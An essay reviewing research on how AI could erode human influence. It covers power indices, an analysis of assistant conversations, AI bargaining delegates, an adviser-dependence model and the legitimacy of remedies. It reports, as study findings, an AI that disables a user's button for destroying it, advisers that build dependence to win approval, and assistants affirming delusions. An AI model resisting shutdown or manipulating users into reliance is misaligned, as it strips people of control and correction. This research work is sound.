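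Kim and colleagues would publish a profile of each group, figures for each relation and a written report. These would be much harder to summarise than P, but more useful to someone who wants to know which imbalance to correct. They do not aim for equal power, since governments arguably should have more say over regulation than companies do. They hope the index could become as influential as the measure of market concentration used in American antitrust law.

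So far the index is only a framework. Kim and colleagues recommend that experts from all four groups choose the indicators through repeated rounds of anonymous surveys and interviews, so that people from large companies do not dominate. They tentatively conclude that the technology sector is gaining power over the rest, based on cheaper hardware, growing private investment and the wide availability of capable models, not on measurements made with the index.

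The groups are also very broad, as Kim and colleagues recognise. "Civil society" includes both the people who protested against facial recognition in Detroit and the crime victims cited by the protesters' opponents on the council. A gain for civil society as a whole could hide a loss for either. The index also does not include AI systems as a group, so it could show power shifting from government to companies but not from all four groups to AI.

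### What 1.5 million conversations show

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) took a more direct approach in *Who's in Charge?*. They analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain did this research at Anthropic. Their two co-authors also helped write the paper by Kulveit and colleagues.

They called a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements do not reflect her own values, or her actions go against those values. A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so they mostly measured the *potential* for these outcomes. For example, they looked for assistants confirming delusions, users leaving moral judgements to the assistant, and users asking for a complete breakup script and accepting it word for word.

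To protect privacy, AI models read the conversations. One Claude model screened out irrelevant ones, such as purely technical requests, and a more capable one rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe. On a test set, over 95% of the ratings were within one level of a human's. That is a lenient standard, because a rater who always answered "mild" would meet it in every case except the severe ones. The screening step kept almost 90% of the test conversations that contained anything moderate or severe.

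Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential for distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such cases daily. Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, and in 0.018% they had acted in ways that seemed contrary to their values. Some regretted sending messages the AI had drafted, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, because a person who regrets following advice may never return to say so.

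The rates varied greatly by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which accounted for about 40% of all use. This is good evidence that the amount of AI use is a poor guide to this kind of harm, as the forum post suggested.

Sharma and colleagues then examined over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe cases became more common, with a sharp increase around June 2025. New Claude models came out at about that time, but the increase was spread over several months. Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether the models had changed, whether people had become more willing to confide in them, or whether different people were leaving ratings. People who rate conversations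 are also not typical users.

The study covers one company's product and looks at each conversation separately, so it cannot follow anyone's life over time. It also provides little evidence about humanity's influence over institutions, because Sharma and colleagues define empowerment within a person's existing situation. Even a prisoner can be empowered in this sense if she understands her circumstances and acts on her own values. A citizen whose government no longer needs her could talk to an honest assistant every day and never appear in the study's figures.

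They suggest one way the two problems could be connected. Before people have to compete with independent AI systems, they will probably compete with teams of other people who use AI. If those teams work faster but their output reflects their members' values less well, important work could drift away from human values while humans still seemed to be doing it. The study does not test this.

### When an indicator becomes a target

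Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to become unreliable once people try to improve it, and each of these indicators is open to this problem. A government that had to keep the labour share above 50% could make companies pay people to do nothing. Wages would stay high, but the workers would have no leverage, since nothing would stop if they went on strike. An agency that had to override 5% of AI recommendations could override harmless ones at random. Participation thresholds are especially vulnerable because they are targets from the start, and a company could meet them by appointing people who sign whatever they receive.

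User ratings show how this could happen in AI training. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. This was true even when users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Ratings fell below average only when users had handed over actions or value judgements and appeared to regret it. A company that trained its assistant only to win approval might therefore make it more disempowering. But in a test on invented prompts, using a standard model of human preferences to choose answers did not much change how often they were disempowering.

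Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that someone could manipulate their measure through its list of possible goals, for example by dividing some goals into many more variations than others. If the list includes 32 flavours of ice cream as separate goals, a good ice cream shop is worth 5 bits, while the freedom to leave a bad employer may count as a single goal. In an appendix, they describe an alternative that takes the goals directly from the AI's model of the world, but someone still has to decide how detailed that model is.

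They intend their measure as a target for AI systems, which might exploit its flaws much more thoroughly than an official would. The formula almost certainly leaves out some important aspects of power, and an AI that maximised it fully could drive those to undesirable extremes. They therefore want the AI only to tend towards actions that score well.

One of their own results suggests that an AI following this objective might overrule someone's decision to get rid of it, to preserve her own power. They analysed an AI system that helps a person and controls whether she has a button to pause it and a button to destroy it. In most cases, the AI leaves the pause button working but disables the destroy button, because destroying the AI would permanently deprive her of its help. In one simulation, where the AI's help raised her baseline power from 90 bits to 100, it left her the pause button only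 if it estimated that the chance of her pressing it was below about one in eleven at each opportunity.

Heitzig and Potham list this as a possibly undesirable effect and suggest ways to soften some of these effects. Designers could make the AI assume that it might break down or become corrupt, so that it avoids making people too dependent on it. They could also give the AI other aims and use the measure as a limit, forbidding actions that the AI expects to reduce human power in the long run. A limit would give the AI less reason to keep raising the score, but someone with the authority to choose the list of goals would still have to choose the right one.

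## AI-assisted coordination and redesigned institutions

People can use a measure to see that they are losing influence, but they still need a way to act together. Supporters of AI delegates hope that these systems will let millions of people negotiate over harms that are now too scattered to bargain over. Other researchers would change institutions through rules for AI companies, required human oversight, taxes and constitutional duties.

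### Cheap bargaining

The economist Ronald Coase argued that a polluter and a neighbour could settle their conflict privately if bargaining were cheap and easy. It usually isn't, because someone has to find everyone affected, agree on terms with them and enforce the result. Governments often fall back on bans and taxes because these *transaction costs* are too high.

Krier argues in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* that AI delegates could remove most of them. Krier works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. In one of his examples, the delegate of a family whose child has asthma quotes diesel trucks a high price for using the street. A delivery company's AI then works out whether to pay or take another route. If a neighbour in labour needs to get to hospital, the delegates drop the price to zero. Obadia (2026) describes a similar future in the plan for a research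 programme at ARIA, a British public funding agency.

An invented example shows how cheaper bargaining could make a deal worthwhile. The fans of a data centre disturb 2,000 households, each of which would pay up to $200 a year for quiet, or $400,000 in total. Quieter fans would cost the company $250,000 a year, leaving a net gain of $150,000. But if negotiating takes $100 of each household's time and money, the talks cost $200,000, which is more than the gain. If a delegate can negotiate for $1 per household, the talks cost only $2,000. Each household could then pay the company $160, leaving the household $39 better off and the company $70,000 better off.

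This deal assumes that the company has a right to make noise. If the households had a right to quiet, the company would buy the fans, because the households' permission would cost at least $400,000. The neighbourhood becomes quiet either way, but the households pay $320,000 in the first case and nothing in the second.

The starting rights can also determine whether the noise stops. If the households could afford only $100 each, they would raise $200,000, which is too little for the fans. If they had a right to quiet, they could refuse the noise however poor they were. Krier accepts this and says a poor farmer might sell a factory the right to pollute only because he needs cash. He leaves the choice of starting rights to existing law and democratic politics.

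People also have reasons to lie about what they want. A household that expects its neighbours to pay for quiet may claim not to mind the noise, and a homeowner may demand an absurd sum from a developer who needs everyone's consent. Krier suggests that homeowners form a bargaining club in which each privately enters the lowest sum she would accept, and software turns these into one offer with the same price for all. He says members would then do best to be honest, since exaggerating could prevent the deal without raising their own payment. But the common price has to be based on some members' figures, so some could still gain by exaggerating. Krier would also charge people who repeatedly name extreme prices.

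Krier keeps dangers such as the release of a pandemic virus out of the bargaining, because no price would make them acceptable. He leaves them to the state, which would also provide courts to enforce the delegates' contracts.

### What a delegate needs to succeed

The data centre example assumes that each delegate knows what its household wants, that the company's AI cannot outwit the delegate, and that the household has money or rights to bargain with.

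Krier is optimistic about access to computing power, because a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's. He suggests that governments could fund a basic delegate for people who cannot afford one, as they fund public defenders. Kulveit is less hopeful in *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement*, because companies and states can pay for stronger AI than individuals can. Even with equally capable models, he expects a company's AI systems to share information and strategy easily, while delegates loyal to thousands of different people struggle to coordinate. Krier, by contrast, thinks the delegates of 10,000 residents could form a coalition against a polluter almost instantly.

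Which of them is right probably depends on how much the residents agree. In the data centre example, every household wants quiet and they differ only over price, so a coalition is easy to form. If 500 of the households had someone employed at the data centre, the residents' delegates would have to settle a conflict of interest before they could bargain with the company.

The need for something to bargain with is harder to meet. A commenter on Greenblatt's post asked what a delegate could do for a labourer who is outclassed by robots and has no other resources. It could do little, because delegates make it easier to use power that people already have. A household with no money and no right to quiet would gain nothing from even a perfect delegate. Greenblatt says that people would need their delegates before they lost power.

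### Mediation and public input

AI can also help people who do their own deliberating. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues introduced in 2024. Participants write their opinions on an issue, a language model drafts statements the group might accept, and the model revises the drafts after participants criticise them. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) reports that the machine's statements got better ratings than those of human mediators in a large British study. But participants still have to read, write and return for the next round, which limits how many issues anyone can deal with.

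For Collective Constitutional AI (2024), Anthropic polled about 1,000 American adults, and the researchers trained a model to follow principles drawn from their answers. This approach takes far less of people's time than a delegate that consults them on every issue. But it produces one set of principles for everyone, so a participant who disagrees with the result has no representative of her own.

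### How faithful delegates are

Habermolt is a public website that goes further than the Habermas Machine by letting AI agents deliberate while their users are away. An agent interviews its user, keeps notes, and can then join debates, where it writes an opinion for the user, ranks proposed group statements, and may add a statement of its own. When Low and colleagues studied the site, it had 159 agents and 2,404 opinions in 140 debates.

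Agents' opinions were more alike when written from existing notes than when written after interviewing users about the topic. The average similarity was 0.745 without a new interview and 0.649 with one, where 1 means the texts have the same meaning. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase about technical safety governance. Agents with longer notes did not write more distinctive opinions. This is probably because the model defaults to similar opinions when it lacks information about the user's view, though only 33 of the opinions came from topic interviews, and those users may have been unusual.

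Users could correct anything their agents wrote, and the site emailed them each week about an action that looked likely to misrepresent them. Only eight of 91 users revised an opinion. Some of the others may have been satisfied, but it seems unlikely that all had checked. Correcting an agent's notes also changes only what the agent writes in future, so an agent that writes often can leave the same mistake in dozens of old debates.

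Low and colleagues then compared ten ways of producing a group statement. The site's own method, in which agents write and rank the candidates, produced the statements that best represented the agents' opinions, but these statements were vague. Two AI judges gave them 1.5 and 2.2 out of 5 for how ready they were to put into practice, while statements by a single AI told to be specific scored 2.9 and 3.9. AI models also judged how representative the statements were, so the comparison does not show that the users would have agreed with those judgments.

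*Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) tested fidelity more directly by comparing AI agents' choices with those of the people they acted for. One agent learned from a person's earlier choices, and another learned from the person's written instructions. For about three-quarters of people, the agent that learned from choices did at least as well as the other. Most people delegated to the agent they expected to do better, but those who picked the agent that learned from instructions were, on average, wrong about which was better. People may therefore have trouble telling whether a delegate is faithful.

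Past choices can mislead a delegate too, because people choose from what they think they can get. A delegate that learned from the past choices of the mothers in Arnstein's essay would have kept asking for playgrounds.

AI delegates may also represent minorities less accurately. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025) cites earlier studies in which language models predicted the opinions of majority groups better than those of minorities, and sometimes caricatured the groups they imitated. In another study it cites, models given more personal information about each individual were more accurate and less biased. A delegate that knows only a person's age, sex and race would be a poor representative, but a better one requires the person to hand over a great deal of private information.

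Delegates can also help minorities. *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (2025) studies groups that vote repeatedly, with models voting for absent members based on their past votes. Influence became more equal, and minorities waited less time for an outcome they wanted. The paper assumes that preferences stay the same and that voters do not influence one another. The model would also have little data on members who have rarely voted.

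Even a perfect prediction doesn't settle what a delegate should do with it. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) gave a model written profiles of voters and told it to act either as a delegate, who follows the voter's wishes, or as a trustee, who looks after her long-term interests. The model could vote differently for the same person depending on the instruction. A model acting as a trustee might correct the voter's mistakes, but it might also overrule her.

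### Influence in a room full of delegates

Giving everyone an AI delegate does not give everyone equal influence. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) ran 5,947 simulated discussions in which AI delegates for invented people divided a budget among four priorities. It measured a person's influence as the share of the final budget that matched the split she wanted. For instance, if she wanted 40/30/20/10 and the group chose 25/25/25/25, the match would be 80%.

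Delegates had more influence when their instructions told them to write longer messages, cooperate less or state their preferences in numbers, and when they spoke later. Of the five models tested, Claude Opus 5 gained the most influence and Mistral Large the least. This supports Kulveit's worry about unequal delegates, although the experiment varied the model and not how much computing power each side could buy.

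Anthis and colleagues then had 746 Americans each try three methods: joining a discussion with AI agents, sending a delegate to one, and giving their views to a single AI that wrote the policy alone. Average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 for taking part directly, 6.9 for the delegate and 6.1 for the single AI. Delegates therefore closed just over half of the gap between the single AI and taking part directly, and they closed 68% of it on a longer satisfaction questionnaire.

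Many participants felt that their delegates had represented them well, though one thought hers had been "steamrolled". Eighty percent were at least moderately worried about people manipulating the system to gain influence. However, the participants were dividing an imaginary budget, and they may feel differently about a delegate that negotiates their rent.

People may also refuse a delegate that would serve them well. In the negotiation experiment of *Choose Your Agent* (2026), participants did best overall when an AI delegate negotiated for them. But when asked which kind of help they would choose next time, 107 wanted an adviser, 47 a delegate and 37 a coach. One participant who preferred the adviser wrote, "I don't trust AI bots".

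### How an adviser gains power

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) shows mathematically how a person could lose control even when an AI only advises her. An adviser seems safer than a delegate because she can ignore its advice. In the paper's everyday example, a driver asks an AI for directions. It is usually right, so she stops checking, and a year later she can't find the way alone.

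The model follows the share of a person's behaviour that the advice directs, ε (epsilon). After each message, reliance becomes:

new ε = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

Here η (eta) is how strongly the message builds reliance, and δ (delta) is how quickly reliance fades. A flattering message might have a high η. Growth slows as ε approaches 1, because less independent behaviour is left to capture.

Oberman's index of disempowerment compares what the person could have attained without the adviser with what she can attain now, judged by her original goals. The loss includes any worse situation the adviser has already steered her into. It also includes the drop in what she can guarantee herself from here on, because the adviser could use its influence against her. The index then credits the adviser for any help it actually provides. Like Maas and Moreno Inglés, Oberman draws on the idea of freedom from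 domination.

ε can grow even if an adviser has no plan to gain power. Oberman assumes that the adviser receives approval from its user, and that people who rely on it more approve of it more. In his numerical example, a message that builds dependence lowers approval by 0.1 points now because it is less useful. It also raises a new user's reliance by 0.01, which adds 0.01 points of approval in every later round, with each round counting 5% less than the one before. If the adviser sends such a message at the start of a 15-round session, the later gains total about 0.097 points, so it does better by just answering. In a 16-round session, the gains total about 0.102 points, so it does better by building dependence.

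If the relationship continued without a break and reliance never faded, Oberman's formulas imply that this adviser would build dependence for 64 rounds and then direct about 47% of the person's behaviour. A safety test at launch would not detect this because ε would still be zero.

Oberman finds that a fixed cap on ε limits how much of the person's future the adviser can control, and that wiping its memory often enough removes the incentive to build dependence. Either measure would make the adviser less useful without undoing harm it had already done. He also doubts that a cap imposed by an institution would stay fixed if the people running the institution also depended on AI advice.

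The model is a worst-case argument, and its numbers do not come from observations of real people. One of its assumptions has some support, though, because Sharma and colleagues found that users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for disempowerment.

A person in the model cannot learn from the advice, because she either follows it or does what she would have done anyway. A real driver might infer from an odd route that there is traffic ahead and choose a better route herself. The model also excludes changes in what people want and the loss of skills they no longer use, either of which could make matters worse. It covers only one person with one adviser, so it cannot show what happens when a whole government relies on the same system.

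### Rules for AI companies

Greenblatt's first proposal is mandatory interoperability. AI companies would have to give outsiders enough access to retrain their models, so that many firms could compete to offer versions loyal to the user. Either inspectors would check that the access was real, or companies would hand their models to secure third parties that would provide it. A separate safeguard would block help with making bioweapons. Companies could still charge for their models, which makes the proposal easier to accept than a rule requiring free release.

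The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, has already proposed requiring dominant platforms to let other companies' software act for users, which it calls "delegability". This would help delegates work across platforms, and *The Coasean Singularity?* identifies that ability as one of the things that will determine how AI agents change markets.

Greenblatt would accept an industry norm, but companies could drop it whenever it became inconvenient, so a legislature would probably have to pass a law. The law would have the most effect in countries that are home to leading AI companies. A company could still weaken it by banning rivals under its terms of service or by keeping its best models for itself. Greenblatt therefore wants to restrict such bans and have companies release new models more often.

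Governments could undermine Krier's scheme too. A commenter on his post imagined a state that required every delegate to obey the law before its user, then rewrote the law to give itself control. Krier's plan also puts the law before the user, so that delegates won't help with fraud or murder. Any law-abiding delegate carries the risk of such a takeover, and only courts and elections can keep that risk small.

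### Oversight, taxes and public wealth

Legislatures and regulators could require a human to approve important decisions, perhaps with minimum numbers of people, as RAND suggests. Kulveit and colleagues recognised that competition threatens such rules. Oberman adds that an AI system can also undermine them by learning to win the approval of the person meant to check it. An official who sees only the AI's own summary is in a weak position to disagree. The rule would need to give her time and other sources of information. If it required only her signature, her employer could quietly cut both without breaking the law.

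A tax on AI income could pay for human roles that employers would otherwise cut, such as inspectors or the care assessors whom American states struggled to replace. In the invented country where AI pushed wages down to 10 of 200 units of national income, a 1% tax on the other 190 units would raise 1.9 units, enough to increase total wages by nearly a fifth.

A national legislature would have to pass this tax and keep voting to spend the money on people. Any later budget could end the spending, and companies could move profits abroad unless other countries adopted similar taxes. The jobs would also give people little power if nothing depended on them. An inspector can hold up a dangerous factory if the law requires the inspector's signature, but someone paid to watch a machine has no such power. In The Intelligence Curse, Drago and Laine prefer tying each AI agent that earns money to a person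 and taxing that person's income.

Institutions that keep serving people whose work nobody needs are the hardest to design. A legislature could create Drago and Laine's proposed public wealth fund, which would own shares in highly automated companies. Their proposed duty to meet basic needs would require a constitutional amendment in most countries, and both measures depend on the government continuing to obey its own rules.

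Krier calls this difficulty the "political Coase theorem" problem and credits it to the economist Daron Acemoglu. Two companies can make a binding deal because a court will enforce it, but no higher authority can enforce a state's promises. Krier hopes that automated audits and public records would deter rulers from breaking their word. Exposure works only while rulers have something to fear from the people who learn about it, such as losing an election or the army's loyalty. These safeguards would therefore have to be in place, with support from people who hold real power, before governments could do without their citizens.

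### What delegates would replace

Critics object that political activity is also how people form their views and build power. Low and colleagues acknowledge that on Habermolt the human is absent from the stage where most deliberation happens. The Philadelphia residents who rewrote part of the city's application gained an organisation, a budget and experience of winning. If AI delegates had negotiated the same text overnight, residents might have had no organisation to defend it.

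The experiment by Anthis and colleagues provides some evidence about how people form views. People who took part in a discussion changed their own preferred budgets by an average of 15.4 percentage points, compared with 13.9 for those who sent a delegate. The difference was statistically significant but small, so people can apparently change their minds by following a debate among machines. But all the other speakers were AI systems in both cases, so the experiment could not measure what people gain from meeting human opponents or making allies.

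Defenders reply that most people already act through representatives. Krier points out that mayors and councillors speak for thousands of people whose circumstances they cannot know, inside institutions that few citizens can follow. Someone who works nights and has never attended a planning meeting does not give up any activity when an AI delegate attends for her. Whether the delegate's agreement should bind her is a question about legitimacy.

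This reply is strongest for decisions that people would otherwise have no part in, and weaker where delegates would displace a union or a residents' association that already works. Voters also share their human representatives, so they have to argue with one another about whom to elect and organise to remove someone, whereas a person can dismiss their own delegate without talking to anybody. Delegates could instead be designed to bring people together, for example by telling a tenant that 40 of her neighbours have the same complaint and suggesting a meeting. Anthis and colleagues recommend something close to this, with delegates that amplify people's participation rather than replace it.

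## What makes a remedy legitimate

A town's ban on data centres, a bargain between AI delegates and a law requiring human oversight can all bind people who never agreed to them. Those people still have a reason to accept these decisions if they are legitimate. Supporters of participation usually base legitimacy on having a say in decisions that affect you, and supporters of refusal base it on consent. People who want to protect humanity's overall influence can argue that no procedure is legitimate unless humans still have some influence to exercise through it.

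### A say for everyone affected

The *all-affected principle* is that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. It goes back to a maxim in the Codex of Justinian, a collection of Roman law, that all must approve what touches all. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) introduces a volume of essays by the principle's supporters and critics with an example from Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock*. A billionaire in Texas fires sulphur into the atmosphere to cool the planet, which gives some countries a milder climate and others worse storms. Foreign governments send spies, and one sends soldiers, because their people have no democratic way to influence him.

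The argument begins with the premise that people should have some control over their own lives. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, observes that someone with no say in decisions that significantly affect her is likely to be subject to forces she can barely control. The second premise, a factual one, is that companies and governments make decisions, including decisions about AI, that affect many people who are not their members or citizens. If both premises are true, membership alone cannot determine who gets a say.

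The political scientist Robert Dahl thought this was very likely the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, but he also saw that it could give people a vote in other countries' elections. A friend in Latin America had told him, half seriously, that people there should vote in American elections because the results mattered so much to them.

Robert Goodin, a political philosopher, accepts something close to this. According to Fung and Gray, he argues that everyone in the world should have a vote, through representatives, on every decision that could possibly affect them. It is hard to drop the word "possibly", because nobody knows whom a decision will affect until it is made. In the invented city with forty employers, the vendor's staff might lose their jobs if the city banned the screening software, and some applicants would be shut out of work if the city allowed it. The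 city would therefore need to know the result in advance to limit the vote to the people actually affected.

Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle*, point out that supporters must also decide whether every interest counts or only especially significant ones. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts Goodin's reading as the only coherent one but concludes that it defeats the principle's original purpose. People wanted a rule for drawing the boundaries of a democratic public, and Goodin's reading includes nearly everyone in nearly every decision.

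### Local control or a global public?

One way to keep some local control is to give people influence in proportion to how much a decision affects them. Suppose a town of 10,000 people is deciding whether to host a data centre that trains large AI models, and each resident has 100,000 times as much at stake as each of the other 8 billion people on Earth. If votes were proportional to stakes, the town would still have only a ninth of the total, because everyone else's small stakes add up.

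A threshold that excluded minor interests would return the decision about noise and water to the town. But it would not exclude outsiders from a decision that could cause humanity to permanently lose its influence, since everyone has a great deal at stake. The principle therefore supports letting locals decide about local harms and a global public decide about global ones, and a single data centre can involve both.

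It also covers people not yet born, who cannot vote or attend a meeting. In her chapter on climate change, Melissa Lane faces a similar problem, because the causes and effects of emissions are spread over centuries and nobody can trace one person's loss to one decision. She argues that the people who suffer most harm, or risk of harm, have a claim to greater influence and consideration. Future people can receive only the consideration, but Fung and Gray describe a weak form of influence that would suit them, in which the law obliges decision-makers to review the effects on absent people.

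Someone alive today would still have to say what future people need. A person who expects AI to cure diseases would ask for faster development on future people's behalf, while a person who expects humans to lose control would ask for a halt. Both could be sincere, so appealing to the needs of future people does not settle what to do.

Anna Stilz, another contributor to the volume, argues that giving affected outsiders a say can undermine self-determination. A group governs itself when its members act on shared values and priorities, and outsiders with different priorities could outvote it on its own affairs. Stilz also doubts that a vote would protect the people who most need protection. The Navajo, for instance, may lack the numbers to defend their interests in American elections, and voters in a worldwide public might not have the information or media they need to vote well. She would protect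 important interests with rights.

Defenders of the all-affected principle can reply that having a say need not mean having an equal vote. The philosopher Carol Gould wants outsiders to have democratic input into decisions that affect them, though not necessarily full participation rights. Warren, in *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle* (2024), treats the principle as a claim about who is entitled to inclusion, not a replacement for membership. This reply preserves the group's self-determination, but the group may hear outsiders and then ignore them, as Amsterdam ignored its Participation Council's request to stop Smart Check.

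A rival rule, the *all-subjected principle*, gives a say to everyone under a government's authority. It defines more clearly who gets a say, but it would leave out much of structural risk. No single authority shuts the applicants in the invented city out of work, and people in one country are not subject to the laws under which another country develops AI.

Even when people deserve a say, being affected may also be the wrong reason to give them one. Laura Valentini lived in Britain during the Brexit referendum but could not vote because she was not a citizen. She thinks she was entitled to some influence because she contributed to the cooperative arrangements that sustained the country, and that being greatly affected was not enough. On that view, a writer whose work helped train an AI model might have a stronger claim than someone who merely uses it. People whom AI had made unnecessary to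 the economy would have a weaker claim, so contribution is a dangerous basis for rights if Kulveit and colleagues are right about the future.

### Himmelreich's case against "democratizing AI"

In *Against “Democratizing AI”*, Himmelreich (2022) opposes the demand that more people take part in more decisions about AI, from development to deployment, though he does not oppose democracy. According to Maas and Moreno Inglés, he favours a deliberative approach to governing AI, but thinks that broad participation takes too much money and time and may lead to worse decisions.

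These drawbacks could be justified where a power coerces people, has a pervasive effect on their lives or involves them in a system of cooperation. Himmelreich argues that AI itself does none of these. Courts and other public bodies coerce people with or without AI. Its pervasive effects come from underlying social structures, and it does not create or extend cooperative systems.

Maas and Moreno Inglés stretch the idea of coercion a long way when they reply that people cannot opt out of AI, since few people can opt out of electricity or money either. They argue more convincingly that nobody can separate a system's effects from the society around it, because developers build values into the system, such as a definition of fairness, that affect some groups more than others. Amsterdam made this kind of decision when it chose which errors to equalise in Smart Check.

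Himmelreich's own conditions would justify democratic control of a welfare office, and that control could extend to its software. The dispute is then whether elected councillors are enough or benefit recipients also need a share of the decision. Maas and Moreno Inglés agree that involving everybody is neither feasible nor desirable, and they want representatives of the affected groups instead.

Structural risk supports Himmelreich's argument in one respect. If the danger comes from the combined behaviour of many firms, a seat on one vendor's design team gives people little control over it, and a legislature that can bind every firm would serve them better. Maas and Moreno Inglés largely agree, since they also want changes to law and ownership. But Himmelreich's argument does not show that existing legislatures represent the people most at risk, or will act. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues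 (2025) go further in *Don’t Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, describing eight common sceptical arguments as misconceptions, though they acknowledge that people still disagree about what democratizing AI means.

### Non-domination

Maas and Moreno Inglés base the right to participate on the ideal of non-domination, which gives a narrower test of who needs a say. Gray, in his own chapter of the volume, wants people to have influence where others hold power over them, so that they can defend themselves against domination and against others taking over their judgement. A town's neighbours may dislike its new road without being under the town's power, in which case this test would not give them a say.

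In the invented city, the vendor can keep an applicant out of every job, which no single employer can do. It could change the pass mark without telling anyone, and applicants would have no way to object. On this view, applicants already need protection from the vendor, however careful it has been so far.

But some structural harms have no such master. If thousands of firms replace their workers because their rivals have done so, it is unclear whose will the workers are subject to. Clarissa Hayward's work on American schools suggests an answer. She argues that poor and segregated school districts suffer less from deliberate exclusion than from the combined decisions and non-decisions of school boards, zoning commissions, banks, estate agents and others. She would apply the principle to this structural power too, and suggests regional governance through which residents of disadvantaged districts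 could influence it.

People cannot veto a pattern, so somebody first has to create an institution that can change it and that answers to them. Such an institution could also come to dominate people. In *When is AI democratic?*, Nasi (2026) calls AI democratic only when it helps redistribute power and make relations more equal, in both its design and its effects on society. The same test could apply to the institution. Even a carefully participatory project would fail it if the project left power more concentrated.

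### Consent and the community veto

The argument from consent starts with a central premise of the case for refusal, that people who could not have refused have not consented. So if an AI system may go ahead only with a community's consent, the community must have a veto.

The first premise is sound, as British colonial rule illustrates. In the 1920s the British Empire governed parts of tropical Africa through local rulers and chiefs, under a policy called the "Dual Mandate". Birhane and colleagues describe how colonial officials used this appearance of participation to claim legitimacy while requiring people to obey colonial rules. Local people's participation in government did not mean they had agreed to imperial rule.

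The condition in the last step is more doubtful. Most laws bind people who voted against them, and few supporters of democracy think each of those people should have a veto. Consent may be one of several routes to legitimacy. A government could admit that a community has not consented and still claim a right to build, for example because an elected parliament approved the project after a fair hearing. It would then have to defend that decision openly.

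A veto is hardest to justify when outsiders bear the loss. Suppose a company wants to build a data centre beside a town of 5,000 people, and offers to pay for a power line that would save each of 200,000 households in the region $30 a year. If the town refuses because of the noise, the region misses out on $6 million a year, though none of the households outside the town agreed to that.

If everyone who loses out from a decision may veto it, the town can veto the building, any other household can veto the refusal, and nothing the region does is legitimate. Supporters of the veto have to distinguish between harming people and declining to benefit them. The company would take away the town's quiet, while the town's refusal takes away nothing the households already had. This distinction is reasonable, but like Krier's bargaining scheme, it rests on a view about what people are entitled to. It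 would not justify a town in blocking repairs to a line that a nearby hospital depended on.

In a worse version of the case, the company moves the project to a poorer town that has no power to refuse. Warren notes in *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle* that people in one polity can experience another's democratic decision as oppression or domination. The first town's residents made their decision democratically, but it also helped decide where the noise went. Hayward's schools follow a similar pattern, because local control and funding reinforce the advantages of rich districts.

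Defenders of refusal can fairly reply that the injustice lies in the second town's lack of a veto. With the same power, it could also refuse or demand better terms. But a legal veto might not be enough if the town were so poor that it needed any employer it could get. A local veto is therefore easiest to defend when the system mainly burdens the people who hold the veto, as when a city uses facial recognition on its own residents. Where refusal shifts the burdens to other people, a wider public has a claim to set the limits.

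### Acting before there is a mandate

People who want to protect aggregate human influence face a different problem, because no global public exists to authorise them. Their best argument is that human influence is a precondition of legitimacy. People can elect, consent, object or revoke only if their actions make a difference. If humanity lost its influence for good, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, no later procedure could correct the mistake. And if agreeing on a worldwide mandate would take longer than the loss itself, waiting could make a mandate impossible, so some protection may begin without one.

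The same reasoning limits what the protectors may do. They may keep humans able to reverse an AI system's decisions, but they may not choose how society should use AI for the next century. Similarly, a caretaker government may keep the courts open and hold an election, but it has no authority to redesign the tax system.

The obvious objection is that people who want power can exploit emergencies. Detroit's police decide for themselves which circumstances are urgent enough to bypass the council. A body that protected humanity's influence could likewise declare every challenge to its authority a threat to the human future. By the standard of non-domination, people would be dominated by such a body even if its intentions were good.

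National legislatures still have mandates from their voters, and can already require human oversight or fund research within their borders. Only measures beyond their reach depend on the claim that protection may come first. Those measures should expire unless a wider public renews them, and the people they bind should be able to challenge them in court.

Melissa Williams explains why the all-affected principle does not fully solve the problem of authority. She accepts it as a test of whether an existing democracy is legitimate, but says it gives no guidance on how to build a legitimate order where none exists. For that, she looks to people, not necessarily from the same country, who freely associate to set up institutions that can make binding decisions in their common interest. She suggests that people in many countries who are vulnerable to climate change could do this. Perhaps people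 who expect to lose their influence to AI could too. Their institutions would still need some claim to authority over everyone who had not joined.

Protecting people without asking them can also harm them. Emma Saunders-Hastings and Rob Reich discuss the Gates Foundation, which gave some $100 million for AIDS treatment and care in Botswana. Deaths from AIDS fell significantly, but infant mortality rose and maternal mortality rose sharply. Some critics blame the foundation's higher pay, which they say drew doctors and other health workers away from primary care. The people who suffered had little opportunity to influence the foundation's decisions.

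Authorising the protectors matters even more because they would have to choose what counts as influence. Kulveit and colleagues use "alignment" to mean how far a system satisfies what humans want, and explicitly set aside whether the system is just. That definition suits a forecast about losing control, but protectors who took it as their mandate could preserve a society in which a majority wants to keep a minority powerless. A measure built on the anonymity axiom would not show which group the powerless belonged to. Someone who has spent years under police surveillance may want a definition of influence that includes the power to end that surveillance, and has good reason to distrust a definition that experts chose without her.

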